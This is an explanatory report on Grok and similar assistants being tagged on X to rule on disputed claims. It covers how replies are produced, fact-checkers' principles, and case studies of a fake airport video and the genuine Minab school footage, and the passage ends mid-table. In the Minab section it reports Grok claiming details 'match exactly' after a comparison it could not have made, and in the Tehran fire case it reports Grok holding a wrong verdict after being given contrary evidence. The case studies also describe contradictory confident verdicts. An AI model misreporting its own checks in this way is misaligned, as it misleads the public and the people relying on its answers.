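# How an AI should behave when asked in public to settle a disputed claim

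## How AI assistants came to be asked to settle public arguments

On X (formerly Twitter), users can call an AI assistant into an argument by typing its handle in a reply. The assistant is usually Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, and the best-known way to ask is "@grok is this true?" Grok posts its answer in the thread, where both sides and onlookers can read it. In this report, a public referee is an AI assistant that people call into a public argument to say which factual claim is right, and a tagged reply is the answer it posts.

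In May 2025, for example, a video circulated on X that seemed to show an anaconda several hundred metres long swimming in the Amazon. Grok told users, in Portuguese, that the video was real. Someone had made it with AI, and Grok had even recognised a ChatGPT watermark in it, according to *Fact check* (2025), an article by the German broadcaster DW. Answers like this come quickly. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) collected 169,137 exchanges from the spring of 2025 and found a median wait of 2.68 minutes between question and reply. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026), which studied questions from January and February 2026, reports that replies usually took seconds.

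The verdict in such a reply is its ruling that the claim is true, false, mixed, or cannot be determined. An assistant abstains when it declines to rule true or false because the evidence does not settle the matter. Grok seldom abstains. On the 24,439 posts for which Wack and Warren recovered an answer, it ruled 40.0% true, 37.9% false and 20.0% mixed, and declined to rule on 2.1%. The study did not measure how many of those posts were impossible to settle, so it cannot show whether 2.1% is too low. The categories are also less clear-cut than the decimals suggest. Wack and Warren had another AI model, Claude, sort the replies, and as a check two people sorted 100 of them by hand. The two agreed on the category 84% of the time. Nearly all the disagreements in the exercise were over whether a reply was plainly true or false or was mixed, which people skimming the thread presumably also find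 hard to tell.

### How a tagged reply is made

In Bobek and colleagues' sample, 79.8% of the posts that called on Grok were replies inside an existing thread, so the "this" in "is this true?" usually refers to something earlier in the thread. The assistant has to work out which post the user means and, if that post makes several claims, which one is in dispute.

The best public evidence for what happens next is a system prompt that xAI published in May 2025. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the operator writes and the assistant reads before each user's message. *Grok 系统提示词最新完整版* (2025), published on the Chinese developer site Volcengine, reproduces the English text of the prompt for the @grok bot. The prompt is short and has two blanks that software fills in, one with the user's question and the other with an "analysis of the post". An earlier step must therefore have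 analyzed the post, and that step seems to have included a search, since xAI told the model to treat the analysis as a "first-pass internet search".

Searching for web pages or posts before answering is called retrieval. It does not happen every time. X explains on its help page that Grok decides whether to search public posts and the web. When it doesn't search, its answer is based on the thread and what the model learned in training, which is a poor basis for judging a claim about something that happened that morning.

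The model then writes the reply. In the May 2025 version, xAI asked for a balanced and neutral answer of up to 750 characters, in the language of the question, and told the model to express uncertainty if it was unsure. It also described the model as "extremely skeptical", told it not to defer blindly to mainstream authority or media, and said that the search results "are NOT your beliefs". These instructions are hard to follow together. Scepticism about sources is reasonable when settling a dispute, but a model that distrusts its search results has little else to rely on except its training, and the prompt gives no method for deciding which sources to trust.

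Finally, the software publishes the text under Grok's handle as an ordinary post. The prompt doesn't include a step for a person to review it first. The post is often shorter than the limit. Czopek (2025), a reporter at the American fact-checking site PolitiFact, put the usual length at under 450 characters, or roughly 75 words.

Several things may never reach the model, most importantly video. The published prompt has no separate place for images or footage, and xAI has not documented there whether the earlier step processes a whole clip, samples a few frames or reads only the surrounding text. Sampling frames is a common shortcut. Bobek and colleagues used screenshots in place of videos when they had an AI model classify the exchanges in their study. A model given only sampled frames gets no sound and can miss whatever happens between them.

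Posts can also disappear after users ask about them. When Wack and Warren rechecked in August 2026 the posts that users had questioned in January and February, 11.5% were gone because someone had deleted or removed them or made the account private. X says Grok does not draw on protected posts when it answers other people's questions. Two users who ask about the same claim some months apart may therefore get answers based on different evidence without knowing it.

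It is also unclear whether Grok sees its earlier rulings. The May 2025 prompt has no field for earlier replies on the same claim, but they can turn up by accident when Grok searches public posts, because its own replies are public. xAI evidently knew this. *Don't Change My View* (2025) reprints the company's prompt for the Grok 4 chat assistant, a separate product from the bot. In it, xAI told the model to reject any "inappropriate or vulgar" earlier Grok output it found in search results, but gave no such guidance about earlier output that was merely wrong.

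All of this describes the bot in one month of 2025. The company, which now calls itself SpaceX Super Intelligence, or SpaceXSI, still keeps a public repository of prompts for the chat assistant and the @grok bot on the code-sharing site GitHub, under the name SpaceXAI. But the repository has not always been up to date. In July 2025 the programmer Simon Willison noticed that a sentence xAI had blamed for a run of offensive replies appeared nowhere in the history of its published prompts, which he attributed to a manual process for updating the repository. A published prompt is good evidence of what the company wanted at some point, but weaker evidence of which prompt the bot uses today.

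### Who can call on one

xAI launched Grok in November 2023 for paying subscribers and opened it to other users of X in December 2024. At that stage it was a private chat window. Tagging in threads began on 7 March 2025. The German technology site heise tried it out that day, and heise online's *Grok can now also be marked in posts on X* took most of its account of the rules from Grok itself. Grok said that it would answer any number of replies and that a follow-up question needed no new tag. The reporters sent a follow-up, and Grok did not respond.

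The feature was free for a year, until X restricted it to subscribers on 12 March 2026, a change that Pluboard's *X puts 'Ask Grok' AI replies behind paywall for premium users* (2026) described as quiet. Free users who tagged Grok got a notice that "Ask Grok" was for Premium and Premium+ accounts. Landymore, in *Elon Musk Just Made a Small Change That Speaks Volumes*, guessed that X wanted to cut costs or rein in a bot that kept embarrassing its owner. According to Wack and Warren, X had loosened the rule by October 2026 and was restricting replies to Premium subscribers only when demand was high. That month the company introduced new combined plans, ranging from free to $200 a month, but SpaceXSI's *Introducing The X Subscription* (2026) covers usage allowances, not who may tag the bot in a thread.

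The limit affects fairness as well as revenue. Demand is likely to peak when a big story breaks, and a subscriber can then ask for a ruling on someone else's post, while an author without a subscription cannot ask for that ruling to be reconsidered.

The search firm Perplexity also runs a bot on X, @AskPerplexity, which users call in the same way as Grok. In 2025 the bot also began making eight-second videos with sound on request, according to Digital Watch's *Perplexity AI bot now makes videos on X*, so the same account could both check a video and generate one. Bobek and colleagues listed the bot in 2026 as still available on X, though its access rules are much less well documented than Grok's.

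Meta, which owns the rival network Threads, has been more cautious. Since May 2026 it has let people with public accounts in a few countries tag @meta.ai in a post or reply and get an answer from its Muse Spark model, according to Social Media Today. The feature was still a test in July 2026. It had started in Argentina, Malaysia, Mexico, Saudi Arabia and Singapore, according to Engadget's *All Threads users can now DM Meta AI*, while users everywhere could message the assistant privately. People in the test countries could mute the assistant's replies but could not block the account. Meta's examples of what to ask were where to stream a film and how to cook a dish seen on Threads, but the design does not stop users from asking whether a post is true.

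### What changes when the answer is public

In a private chat, the person who asks the question is also the one who reads the answer. If the answer misses the point, the user can say so and the assistant can try again. The assistant can write as much as it needs to, and it is expected to adapt to the user.

A thread has at least two parties who want different answers, and the question is often a tactic in their argument. Wack and Warren classified 24.4% of the questions in their collection as rhetorical or as containing no real question. Some users tag Grok simply to mock whoever wrote the post. The person who asks may not need an answer, but the ruling still affects the person whose post is being examined, who did not ask for one.

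Adapting answers to the user is helpful when someone wants a recipe, but it becomes a problem when an assistant is asked to settle an argument. X says on its help page that it may give xAI a user's profile, posts, interests and past interactions with Grok to tailor the answers. It does not make clear there whether this extends to tagged replies. If it does, two people on opposite sides of an argument could get different rulings on the same claim because of who they are, which would be a serious fault.

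Bystanders also read these replies, though usually not many do. The median reply in Bobek and colleagues' data had 44 views and no likes, reposts or replies, and they concluded that Grok may work more like a private resource than a public intervention. That is a fair reading of the typical case, but the median doesn't reflect the few replies that appear under widely read posts, and those are the ones that do damage when they are wrong. Even 44 readers are many more than a private chat has, and most of them don't know what the assistant looked at.

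In the same data, 76.8% of users called on Grok only once. The true share is probably lower, since a random sample of replies will catch many repeat users just once, but the first answer is often the only one. An assistant has to fit the claim it is judging, the verdict, the reason and any doubt into that answer's 75 words, and doubt is the easiest of these to drop. X's help page warns that Grok "may confidently provide factually incorrect information" and advises people to check what it tells them, but readers don't see this warning in the thread.

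People also share screenshots of replies outside the thread, often cropped to the answer, so a reply beginning "Yes, that's accurate" can end up next to a claim it was never about. Screenshots can outlast the original posts. When Czopek wrote about a batch of offensive Grok posts in July 2025, the posts were already gone and screenshots were the record. People who see only a screenshot miss any correction posted later in the thread. A tagged reply should therefore name the claim and give the date as well as the ruling, so that it makes sense on its own.

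### What human fact-checkers promise

Human fact-checkers did this job before AI assistants did, and they wrote down rules for it. The International Fact-Checking Network, based at the Poynter Institute in Florida, has had a code of principles since 2016, and outside assessors examine the organisations that apply to sign it. Signatories make five commitments: to be non-partisan and judge every claim by the same standard; to disclose their sources in enough detail for readers to repeat the work; to explain their methods; to reveal who funds them; and to correct mistakes openly.

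Some experts would say that assistants should not settle disputed claims. Felix Simon of the Oxford Internet Institute told DW that systems such as Grok "should not be seen as fact-checking tools", because nobody knows how consistently they perform, especially on hard cases. Tommaso Canetta of the Italian fact-checking project Pagella Politica allowed that they can help with very simple checks. Both may well be right about how far to trust the answers. But people still ask, and the assistant has to respond somehow, even if only to decline. The code is a sensible place to look for guidance on how to respond.

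Its promise of a single standard is the one that applies most directly to AI assistants. An assistant is consistent if it gives the same verdict on the same claim, whoever asks and however they ask, unless the evidence has changed. An assistant may judge the same video thousands of times, starting afresh each time, so it can contradict itself in a way that a newsroom, which checks a claim once and publishes one article, rarely does. Consistency also requires an assistant to resist leading questions, because the user chooses how the claim is worded, whereas a human fact-checker chooses the wording themselves.

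Czopek's article on Grok is far better sourced than most of Grok's own answers. It lists about sixty sources, from interviews to individual posts. Of the Grok answers that Wack and Warren examined, 30.4% named a source or gave a link, 59.8% referred to unnamed reports or searches, and 9.8% offered no evidence. Lack of room is a weak excuse for leaving out a link, which takes up very little space.

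If the evidence is to decide the verdict, an assistant should hedge or abstain when the evidence is thin. This is harder for an assistant than for fact-checkers, who choose their claims and can quietly drop any they cannot settle. Fact-checkers also choose mostly falsehoods. Wack and Warren cite a count in which True and Mostly True made up only 11% of PolitiFact's verdicts and 29% of Snopes's. An assistant is asked about whatever people doubt, true or false, often within hours of the event. People notice if it ignores a claim, so it has to tell someone who wanted a yes, in public, that it can't settle the question. When it does give a verdict, it should say how sure it is.

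To correct itself openly, an assistant has to mention its earlier answer and say what changed. Otherwise, if it says "true" at noon and "false" at three, readers cannot tell whether it learned something in between or is just unstable. This is hard for a system that may not see its own earlier replies.

Signatories promise that funders will have no say in their conclusions, but the company that pays for Grok also writes its system prompt, and Musk is a party to many of the arguments people ask Grok to settle. A newspaper owner who wants to slant its fact-checks has to get past reporters and editors, any of whom might object or resign. With an assistant, Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute told Czopek, "a single sentence can fundamentally change the way these systems respond".

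## The fake airport video of June 2025: consistency across repeated questions

Consistency is the easiest of these duties to check from outside. Anyone can show that an assistant contradicts itself by comparing two of its answers, without having to find out the truth, which they would need to show that a verdict is wrong.

In June 2025, during the first days of the war between Israel and Iran, an AI-generated video of a wrecked airport drew more than 6.8 million views on X. The man who posted it presented it as Tel Aviv's airport, insisted that it was real and challenged people to check it with Grok. He tagged Grok himself, and Grok called the video "likely fabricated". Other users went on asking anyway. According to DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war*, they asked 353 times and Grok replied 312 times. (DFRLab is the Digital Forensic Research Lab of the Atlantic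 Council, an American think tank.)

The replies contradicted each other, sometimes within the same minute. Some denied that the airport had been destroyed, while others confirmed the damage. Some blamed a missile that the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen, had fired at Ben Gurion Airport in early May. Others placed the scene in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran. Euronews (2025) quoted one reply saying that the clip "likely shows real damage at Tel Aviv's Ben Gurion Airport" and a later one saying that it "likely shows Mehrabad International Airport in Tehran". Both were wrong, and because both used "likely", readers could not tell whether one was less reliable than the other.

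Grok also described the video as containing the word "Gaza" or the words "Beirut Airport", when the only text in it was "Tel Aviv" in Arabic. Such mistakes are especially misleading because a caption sounds like evidence, and someone reading the reply on a phone may not check the video for it.

A better answer was possible. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, traced a Facebook clip matching the same description to an Instagram account that had shared it on 27 May, more than two weeks before the war began. The airport's layout also did not match Ben Gurion's.

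### What changed when a Community Note appeared

X users can write corrections to posts, called Community Notes. X shows a note publicly only when raters who usually disagree with one another find it helpful. Before the airport video had a note, 31% of Grok's replies said the video showed damage at Tel Aviv's airport. The figure is 34% if we include replies that called the damage real but named another airport.

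X does not record when a note first becomes visible, but the earliest screenshot DFRLab found of the note dates from 2:39 p.m. US Eastern time. Grok began citing the note at 2:40. It went on to cite it 67 times as evidence that the video was not authentic, and its accuracy improved. Some later replies still described the footage as real even though the note was visible under the post, so making good evidence available to an assistant does not guarantee that every reply will use it.

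Grok also gave two users opposite answers about whether an account called Daily Iran Military was the official account of Iran's military. But DFRLab looked at more than 170 of Grok's replies about a rumour concerning an Iranian general, and all of them gave the same answer, that Grok could not verify the claim.

### Why one system gives different answers

Part of the explanation is chance. A language model writes a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. An early draw can decide the rest of the reply. Once a reply has begun "This video likely shows", the natural continuation is the name of an airport.

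Operators can turn this randomness off by having the software always take the most probable token. Even then the answers can vary, as the AI company Thinking Machines explains in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. Servers process many users' requests together, and the number of requests in a batch affects the order in which the hardware adds up numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order gives a slightly different total, which can change the token chosen when two are almost equally probable. Engineers can remove this effect, though the software may then run more slowly.

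How much a model's answers to the same question vary by chance depends heavily on the task. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 judged 774 records of AI agents' work eight times each, with identical input each time. All eight verdicts agreed on 91.1% of the records, and any given verdict differed from the majority about 2.3% of the time. *Artificial intelligence struggles to consistently evaluate scientific facts* (Petrova, 2026) describes an experiment in which ChatGPT was much less consistent. Mesut Cicek of Washington State University and his co-authors took 719 hypotheses from business journals and asked ChatGPT ten times, in identical words, whether research had supported each one. In 2025, all ten answers matched for 73% of the hypotheses, and a few split five to five.

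Claude was a newer model, but it also had the relevant record, whereas ChatGPT had to guess what a study had found, and that difference probably matters a good deal. *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (2026) put 500 claims to a model five times each. The model's confidence clustered near certainty on claims it had information about and spread out on the others. Grok's split of 31 to 69 over one video suggests that it had little information about the video or was not working from the same material each time.

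Grok's search results were almost certainly not the same each time it was asked about the airport video, since two searches a few minutes apart can return quite different posts in the first days of a war. Accurate results can also mislead. DFRLab describes another AI-generated video, of buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv, that Grok repeatedly called real based on reports from CBS News, Newsweek and CNN. The reports established that there had been strikes, but not that the clip showed one. Something similar may have happened with the airport video. Of the two replies that Euronews quoted, one tied the wreckage to the Houthi missile and the other to Israeli strikes on Tehran, so Grok may have picked the location from whichever event its search turned up.

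The model's input also includes the question and the thread around it. A user who asks "is this Tehran?" adds Tehran to that input, as does one who tags Grok under another user's guess that it is Tehran. Mahadevan, the Poynter expert, says in ASL19's *Grok Amplifies Misinformation as Users Turn to it for Iran War Content* that Grok guesses what an image shows partly from the words of the question. But wording can't fully explain Grok's replies in the airport case, because DFRLab found vastly different replies to similar prompts.

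Grok has also given conflicting answers when asked about the same video in different languages. ASL19, the organisation behind the Persian-language fact-checking site Factnameh, reviewed Grok's replies after the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. One widely shared video showed missiles falling in a uniform pattern, with no sound as they hit. When asked in English, Grok said the video was real footage of Iranian strikes on Israel and gave a date. When asked in Arabic, it said the video had nothing to do with Iran and linked it to Gaza. Both answers were wrong, as the video showed clear signs of AI generation.

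One pair of answers cannot prove that language caused the difference, since asking twice in English might also have produced conflicting answers. In the same review, Grok contradicted itself about a fake video of people pledging allegiance to Mojtaba Khamenei, son of Iran's Supreme Leader, and ASL19 does not attribute that to language. Isolating the effect would require asking many times in each language and comparing how often each answer appears. Whatever its cause, a split along language lines does more damage than a random one, because people who read only Arabic and people who read only English will each see consistent answers and will not notice that the other group was told something different.

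### How quickly contradictions pile up

Suppose that each reply endorses the fake video with probability 0.31, regardless of what the other replies say. The chance that all of *n* replies endorse it is 0.31^*n*, and the chance that none of them does is 0.69^*n*. In every other case the thread contains both verdicts, so the chance of a contradiction is

1 − 0.31^*n* − 0.69^*n*.

The chance that five replies include both an endorsement and a denial is 1 − 0.003 − 0.156, or about 84%. This counts every reply that did not endorse the video as a denial, although some may have hedged. With an endorsement rate of 34% instead of 31%, the chance is 87%.

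The table compares this with a much steadier assistant that endorses the fake only 2.3% of the time. That figure is how often Claude's single verdicts differed from the majority in the study of AI agents.

| Replies in the thread | Chance of both verdicts if 31% endorse the fake | Chance of both verdicts if 2.3% do |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 43% | 4% |
| 5 | 84% | 11% |
| 10 | 98% | 21% |
| 30 | over 99.9% | 50% |
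| 100 | over 99.9% | 90% |

The right-hand column is more worrying. An assistant that gets about one in forty answers wrong is very good by current standards, but it still has an even chance of contradicting itself by the thirtieth reply, and the airport video got 312 replies. Training a model to answer the same way however people phrase the question would help on ordinary posts, but on a post that millions of people see, any noise in its answers will eventually lead it to give both answers.

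This calculation assumes that replies are independent. If several replies rely on the same search results, they will tend to be right or wrong together, and the formula will overstate the chance of a contradiction. Suppose that half the time the search returns something that raises the chance of endorsement to 62%, and half the time it returns a clear debunking that lowers it to zero. The average is still 31%, but five replies that share a search contradict each other only 45% of the time. However, if believers and doubters each word their questions to get the answer they want, a thread with both kinds of user will contain both verdicts more often than the formula predicts. The contradictions within a single minute show that the replies did not always agree, but the 84% figure is only illustrative.

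The airport video is also not typical. In Wack and Warren's data, 19,042 posts received at least one clear verdict of true or false from Grok, and only 233 of them (1.2%) received both. That figure is rough. Their sample included one in ten of the matching questions, so it misses many repeat answers about the same post. But Claude and the human checkers classified 3 to 5% of clear verdicts in opposite ways, so some of the 233 may be classification errors. In others, Grok may have had good reason to change its answer.

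When Grok's replies contradict each other, people who believe the video and people who don't can each quote only the reply that supports them, and truthfully say that Grok agrees. Anyone who dislikes an answer can also ask again. At a 31% endorsement rate, a person who wants Grok to endorse the fake needs about three tries on average.

Mei, Wolfe and colleagues, in *Grok in the Wild*, found that half of Grok's replies had 20 or fewer views after 48 hours, so most people who see one reply to a popular post will never see the reply that contradicts it. Being right most of the time also gives little protection. In September 2025 London's Metropolitan Police posted footage of a crowd at that day's "Unite the Kingdom" rally. Full Fact's *No, a Met Police video of the ‘Unite the Kingdom’ rally* (2025) reports that Grok dated the footage correctly many times but said in several replies that it showed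 an anti-lockdown protest in 2020. Some very widely shared posts made the same false claim, and the police had to publish a labelled comparison to prove where they had filmed.

### Telling noise from a justified revision

An assistant should not keep the same verdict just to be consistent, since early evidence is often wrong. A change of verdict is justified if new evidence caused it and the reply says so. The contradictions before 2:39 p.m. fail this test because nothing had happened between replies to justify them. The replies that cited the Community Note are better because they give a reason, but they are open corrections only if they also mention Grok's earlier endorsements.

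Grok has occasionally done this properly. After the police intervened, it told one user that some people, "including a prior Grok response", had mistaken the rally footage for a 2020 protest, and that the police had confirmed it was current. Grok admitted the error and gave the reason for the change, but unfortunately only in a separate reply to that one user.

An AI can quickly gain a legitimate reason to revise a verdict. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that Grok mentioned Factnameh in three replies on 27 February 2026, in 147 the next day, when the war began, and in 214 the day after that. By 8 April the total since the start of the war had reached 560, in 17 languages. If Grok changed its verdict on a video because Factnameh had traced it in the meantime, the change was justified.

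The opposite failure is to keep a verdict when the evidence has changed. In March 2026, a real video from Tehran showed fire running along the drainage canals of a boulevard. Grok said the video showed a 2017 wildfire in Los Angeles. RTÉ's *Grok spreads Iran misinformation after Musk backs it for fact-checking* reports that users challenged the answer and supplied footage of the 2017 fire for comparison, and that Nikita Bier, X's head of product, then told Grok to revise its view in light of a Community Note. Grok replied that it had checked its sources again and that the clip still matched the Los Angeles fire. An assistant shouldn't change a verdict merely because someone tells it to, even a senior manager at X. But people had given Grok a note and a comparison video, and it should have addressed both.

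### Storing a verdict and reopening it

The most direct remedy is for the assistant to investigate a post properly the first time someone asks about it, then store the verdict with its date and evidence. Everyone who asked later would get the same verdict until new evidence called for another check. The assistant should restate the claim in neutral words before checking it, because otherwise the first person to ask would decide how the claim was framed for everyone else. One of the people who asked about the airport video was its uploader.

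A stored finding should also apply to every copy of a clip, since people repost videos. Annie Lab's *Dated AI video used to falsely claim Iran struck Israeli airport* (2026) covers a different fake of Ben Gurion Airport, which an X account posted on 9 August 2026 as footage of a recent attack. The earliest copy Annie Lab found had been on Facebook since 8 March, and versions with Russian and Arabic captions were also circulating. An assistant that stored its finding only under the address of the first post it checked would have to investigate each copy from scratch.

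The same example shows why findings about a clip and verdicts on a claim need separate entries. Ten days after the Facebook post, debris from intercepted Iranian missiles damaged three private jets at the airport. The finding that the clip was probably AI-generated still held, but a stored verdict that the war had done no damage at Ben Gurion would have been out of date.

One objection to storing a verdict is that it can repeat the same error to everybody. If Grok answers 100 people separately, it tells about 31 of them that the fake airport is real. If it answers once and stores the result, there is a 31% chance that it misleads all 100 and a 69% chance that it misleads nobody. The average number of people misled is the same, but storing the answer makes it far more likely that everyone is misled.

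Separate answers offer less protection than this suggests, because they often draw on a common source. In October 2025 the American channel MSNBC showed real footage of a large "No Kings" protest in Boston. A proposed Community Note claimed that the footage was from 2017. According to PolitiFact (2025), AI had written the note, raters had not approved it, and its links did not support it, but some of Grok's replies repeated the claim. Grok took two days to identify the footage as being from 2025, as the debunking site That's Nonsense noted in *Grok inspired Misinformation reveals a premature dependence on “fact Checking AI”*.

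A single stored error is at least easier to deal with. One correction fixes every later answer, and the assistant can also post it under the earlier replies. The operator can also check far more carefully if it makes one check instead of 312. These advantages matter only if reopening a case works, and the Tehran fire shows that it may not. So the assistant should store "cannot be determined" until it has solid evidence, and anyone should be able to reopen a case by supplying an earlier copy of the video, a published fact-check or a displayed Community Note. A proposed note should only prompt the assistant to look at the note's links.

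Another remedy is to generate several answers privately and compare them before posting. If the assistant had drafted five answers about the airport video and posted the majority view, the chance of endorsing the fake would have fallen from 31% to about 18%, again assuming independence. If it had posted a verdict only when all five agreed, the chance would have fallen to 0.3%, and it would have abstained 84% of the time. Abstaining that often would have been reasonable, given how little information Grok seemed to have.

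The method takes several times as much computing, and a weak model would often abstain. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025), which proposes declining to answer whenever repeated answers disagree, calls the idea "simple but inefficient". The small and medium models in its tests gave consistent answers to only about 50 to 80% of questions. Comparing drafts also cannot catch an error the model makes every time. Ghafoor, Manzoor and Hou (2026), in *Beyond Verdicts*, gave several models 84 false health claims, each citing a real study that did not support it, and ran every test three times. With the full study and detailed instructions, Claude Opus 4.7 gave the same verdict all three times on every claim but labelled only about 45% of them incorrect. The drafts need to vary as real questions do, with separate searches, different wording and more than one language, or they may agree only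 because they repeat the same error.

The easiest remedy is for each reply to link to the assistant's earlier replies about the same post. People would then find it harder to pass off one convenient answer as Grok's settled view, though the links would not make the verdicts agree. The assistant would also have a chance to catch a contradiction before posting it, and to explain or avoid it.

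## The Minab school video of March 2026: footage an assistant cannot verify

Grok's worst replies about the fake airport video called it real. In March 2026 Grok made the opposite mistake about a genuine video. On 28 February, the first day of the American and Israeli attack on Iran, missiles hit Shajareh Tayyebeh, an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. Iranian authorities reported around 170 deaths, at least 110 of them schoolchildren (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026, *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War*). A video of a crowd outside the wrecked building spread on X, and people asked Grok when and where it was from.

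*Iran, Pakistan, Kabul?* (Chandra, 2026), an article on the Indian fact-checking site BOOM, describes three incompatible answers that Grok gave about the video on 1 March. Grok first identified it as the aftermath of the Taliban attack on a school in Peshawar, Pakistan, in December 2014. When a user asked for proof, Grok linked to an NBC News report from that year, whose footage looked nothing like the video. Another user pointed this out, and Grok replied that the two were identical: "Crowds, damaged building, smoke, debris, silver car—all match exactly." It added that there had been no strike on an Iranian school. It told other users that the video was from Kabul, where the Islamic State's Afghan branch had attacked a girls' school in May 2021. Later that day it told some users that the footage was from Minab and "matches 100% with today's event".

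The third answer was right. Chandra cites the reporter Nilo Tabrizy, who matched the building to a spot in Minab, and the BBC, which had verified clips from the scene. DW also found the footage authentic. But Grok was equally confident in its wrong answers, so its confidence didn't help readers tell which answer was right. The list of matching details was worse than a bad guess, because Grok presented it as the result of a comparison it cannot have made.

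People then used Grok's errors against news organisations. Grok said a video from the Spanish news agency EFE was an old clip from Kabul, and the Catalan newspaper Ara (2026) reports that the error went viral but the correction did not. Users also accused the Spanish broadcaster RTVE of publishing a fake image. RTVE's fact-checkers, quoted in EBU's *AI on the frontlines*, said Grok stuck to its mistake for hours and accepted unsupported messages from disinformation accounts.

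### How a person checks a video

Tabrizy explained her method in New Lines Magazine's *Investigation Debunks Claims IRGC Bombed Iranian School* (2026). She first looked for the earliest copy of a video of the aftermath by running screenshots from several points in it through reverse image search on Google, Bing and Yandex. The earliest copy she found was from 28 February. An older copy would have proved that the caption was false. Finding none is weaker evidence, since old footage can surface for the first time years later, but if the video showed a notorious attack in 2014, earlier copies would probably be online.

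Grok probably can't do this when someone tags it. xAI's developer guide, *X Search*, describes tools that search posts by keyword or meaning and fetch whole threads. Developers can also let Grok view images and videos in the posts it finds. None of these is a reverse image search, and the public bot may not have every tool that developers get. But an operator could add reverse image search. The experimental agent in *EviScene* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has it and can compare the pictures it finds with the original.

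Tabrizy next tried to locate the school. A source had told her that it stood beside a Revolutionary Guard naval base on Resalat Boulevard, so she spent about 30 minutes following the road on Google Earth and OpenStreetMap, matching large trees and the building's outline to the video. Someone on Telegram had also matched the video to satellite images, which helped her confirm the location. Two other researchers independently found the same coordinates.

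Assistants can help with this step, though not reliably. The investigative group Bellingcat tested 24 AI models on locating its staff's holiday photos, and Google AI Mode did best, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. Full Fact's *From London to Java* describes a fact-checker who used coordinates from ChatGPT to find the site of one clip in a compilation, but the coordinates did not match the video he was trying to check. A wrong suggestion does little harm when someone then checks it against the satellite image, but a tagged assistant that posts the suggestion as its verdict skips that check.

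Weather and landscape can rule out a location. A photo that supposedly showed a stray Iranian missile hitting the school had snow-capped mountains in the background, and Minab has none. Thai PBS's *Images of alleged IRGC missile on Minab’s school* placed the photo at a dental clinic in Zanjan, more than 1,300 km away.

Shadows can also help show where a video was filmed. On level ground, an upright object of height *h* casts a shadow of length *h* / tan *a*, where *a* is the sun's angle above the horizon. In mid-December the sun reaches at most about 33° in Peshawar, so shadows there are at least about 1.6 times the object's height. In Minab at the end of February it reaches about 55°, and midday shadows are about 0.7 times the height. A shadow clearly shorter than the object casting it would have ruled out Peshawar. An assistant can do this arithmetic quickly, but measuring a shadow in shaky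 phone footage is much harder.

Verifiers also try to reach whoever made or posted the picture. In 2025 the news agency AFP traced a viral fake photo to a web developer in the Philippines, who said he had made it "for fun" with Google's image generator (RNZ, 2025). An assistant could ask the uploader in the thread, but a bot that answers within minutes doesn't wait for a reply, and it can't offer a frightened witness a private conversation.

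Finally, the file itself may carry evidence. Google's AI generators add an invisible watermark called SynthID, which its Gemini assistant can detect (Tuquero, 2026, *Social media feeds are awash with Iran war misinformation*). SynthID showed that a picture of a blood-spattered schoolbag published by Iran's embassy in Austria was AI-generated. OpenAI's tools now add the watermark too, and Full Fact's *Viral image of Iran footballer holding pink school bag is AI* used it to show that another tribute to the Minab victims was AI-generated. An assistant with access to the detector can do this check as well as a person can. But a missing watermark proves little, because many generators don't add one.

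Cameras and editing software can also attach a signed record of a file's origin, most often in a format called C2PA Content Credentials. The assistant won't see this record if a platform strips it on upload, as some may. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) adds that the record documents how someone produced and edited the file, and that verifying the event shown requires independent sources.

### Three questions in one

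Someone who asks "is this real?" may want to know whether AI made the file, whether it shows what the caption says, or whether the event happened. The answers can differ, as these examples from the same war show.

| Item | Did AI make it? | Does it show what the caption says? | Did the event happen? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video of the Minab school | No | Yes | Yes | Chandra |
| Photo of an Iranian missile hitting the school | No | No, it shows Zanjan | The school was hit, but evidence points to US missiles | Thai PBS, RTÉ |
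| Video of a burning building in Tel Aviv | No | No, it shows Glasgow | Iranian missiles did hit Tel Aviv | RTÉ, DW |
| Picture of an Iranian footballer with a pink school bag | Yes | No | The team did hold up school bags | Full Fact |
| Video of the sinking of the USS Abraham Lincoln | Probably | No | No credible reports | Tuquero |

Even the question of whether a video is AI-generated may not have a yes-or-no answer. Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu's official account posted a video of him addressing Iranians in Farsi, which he does not speak. RTVE found that the pictures were real and the voice was AI-generated.

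When users asked about the Glasgow fire, Grok said that it was in Tel Aviv, "consistent with reports of Iranian missile debris impacts". It was relying on true reports of strikes, as it had with the fake video of collapsing buildings in June 2025. Such reports are weak evidence that a clip is genuine, because people who fake or recycle footage choose events that are in the news. Suppose a clip is as likely to be false as genuine, every genuine clip matches a reported event, and 90% of false ones do too. Finding a matching report then raises the chance that the clip is genuine from 50% to 1 / (1 + 0.9), or about 53%.

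Grok's correct answer about Minab relied largely on the same weak reasoning. It cited reports of the bombing by Iran's state broadcaster and by EFE, whose own video Grok had called old. Grok made the reverse mistake in a reply that placed the video in Kabul. It objected that only Iranian state media had reported the strike and declared the clip recycled, but doubt about whether an event happened cannot show that footage attributed to it came from somewhere else.

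### What tests of chatbots have found

In October 2025 Musk announced that Grok would soon detect AI-generated videos and trace their origin (OECD, *Elon Musk's Grok AI to Detect and Trace Deepfake Videos*, 2025). Three months later Chomnalez and Marchl published a test of Grok and two rival chatbots for NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation (*AI Fools Itself*, 2026). Analysts used OpenAI's video generator Sora to make 20 videos illustrating false claims and removed the visible watermarks with a free tool. They asked each chatbot "is this real" and "is this AI-generated" about every video, then repeated the test with the watermarks left on.

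| Chatbot | Failed without watermark | Failed with watermark | Disclosed that it could not detect AI content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 95% | 30% | 13% |
| ChatGPT | 92.5% | 7.5% | 2.5% |
| Gemini | 78% | 0% | 10% |

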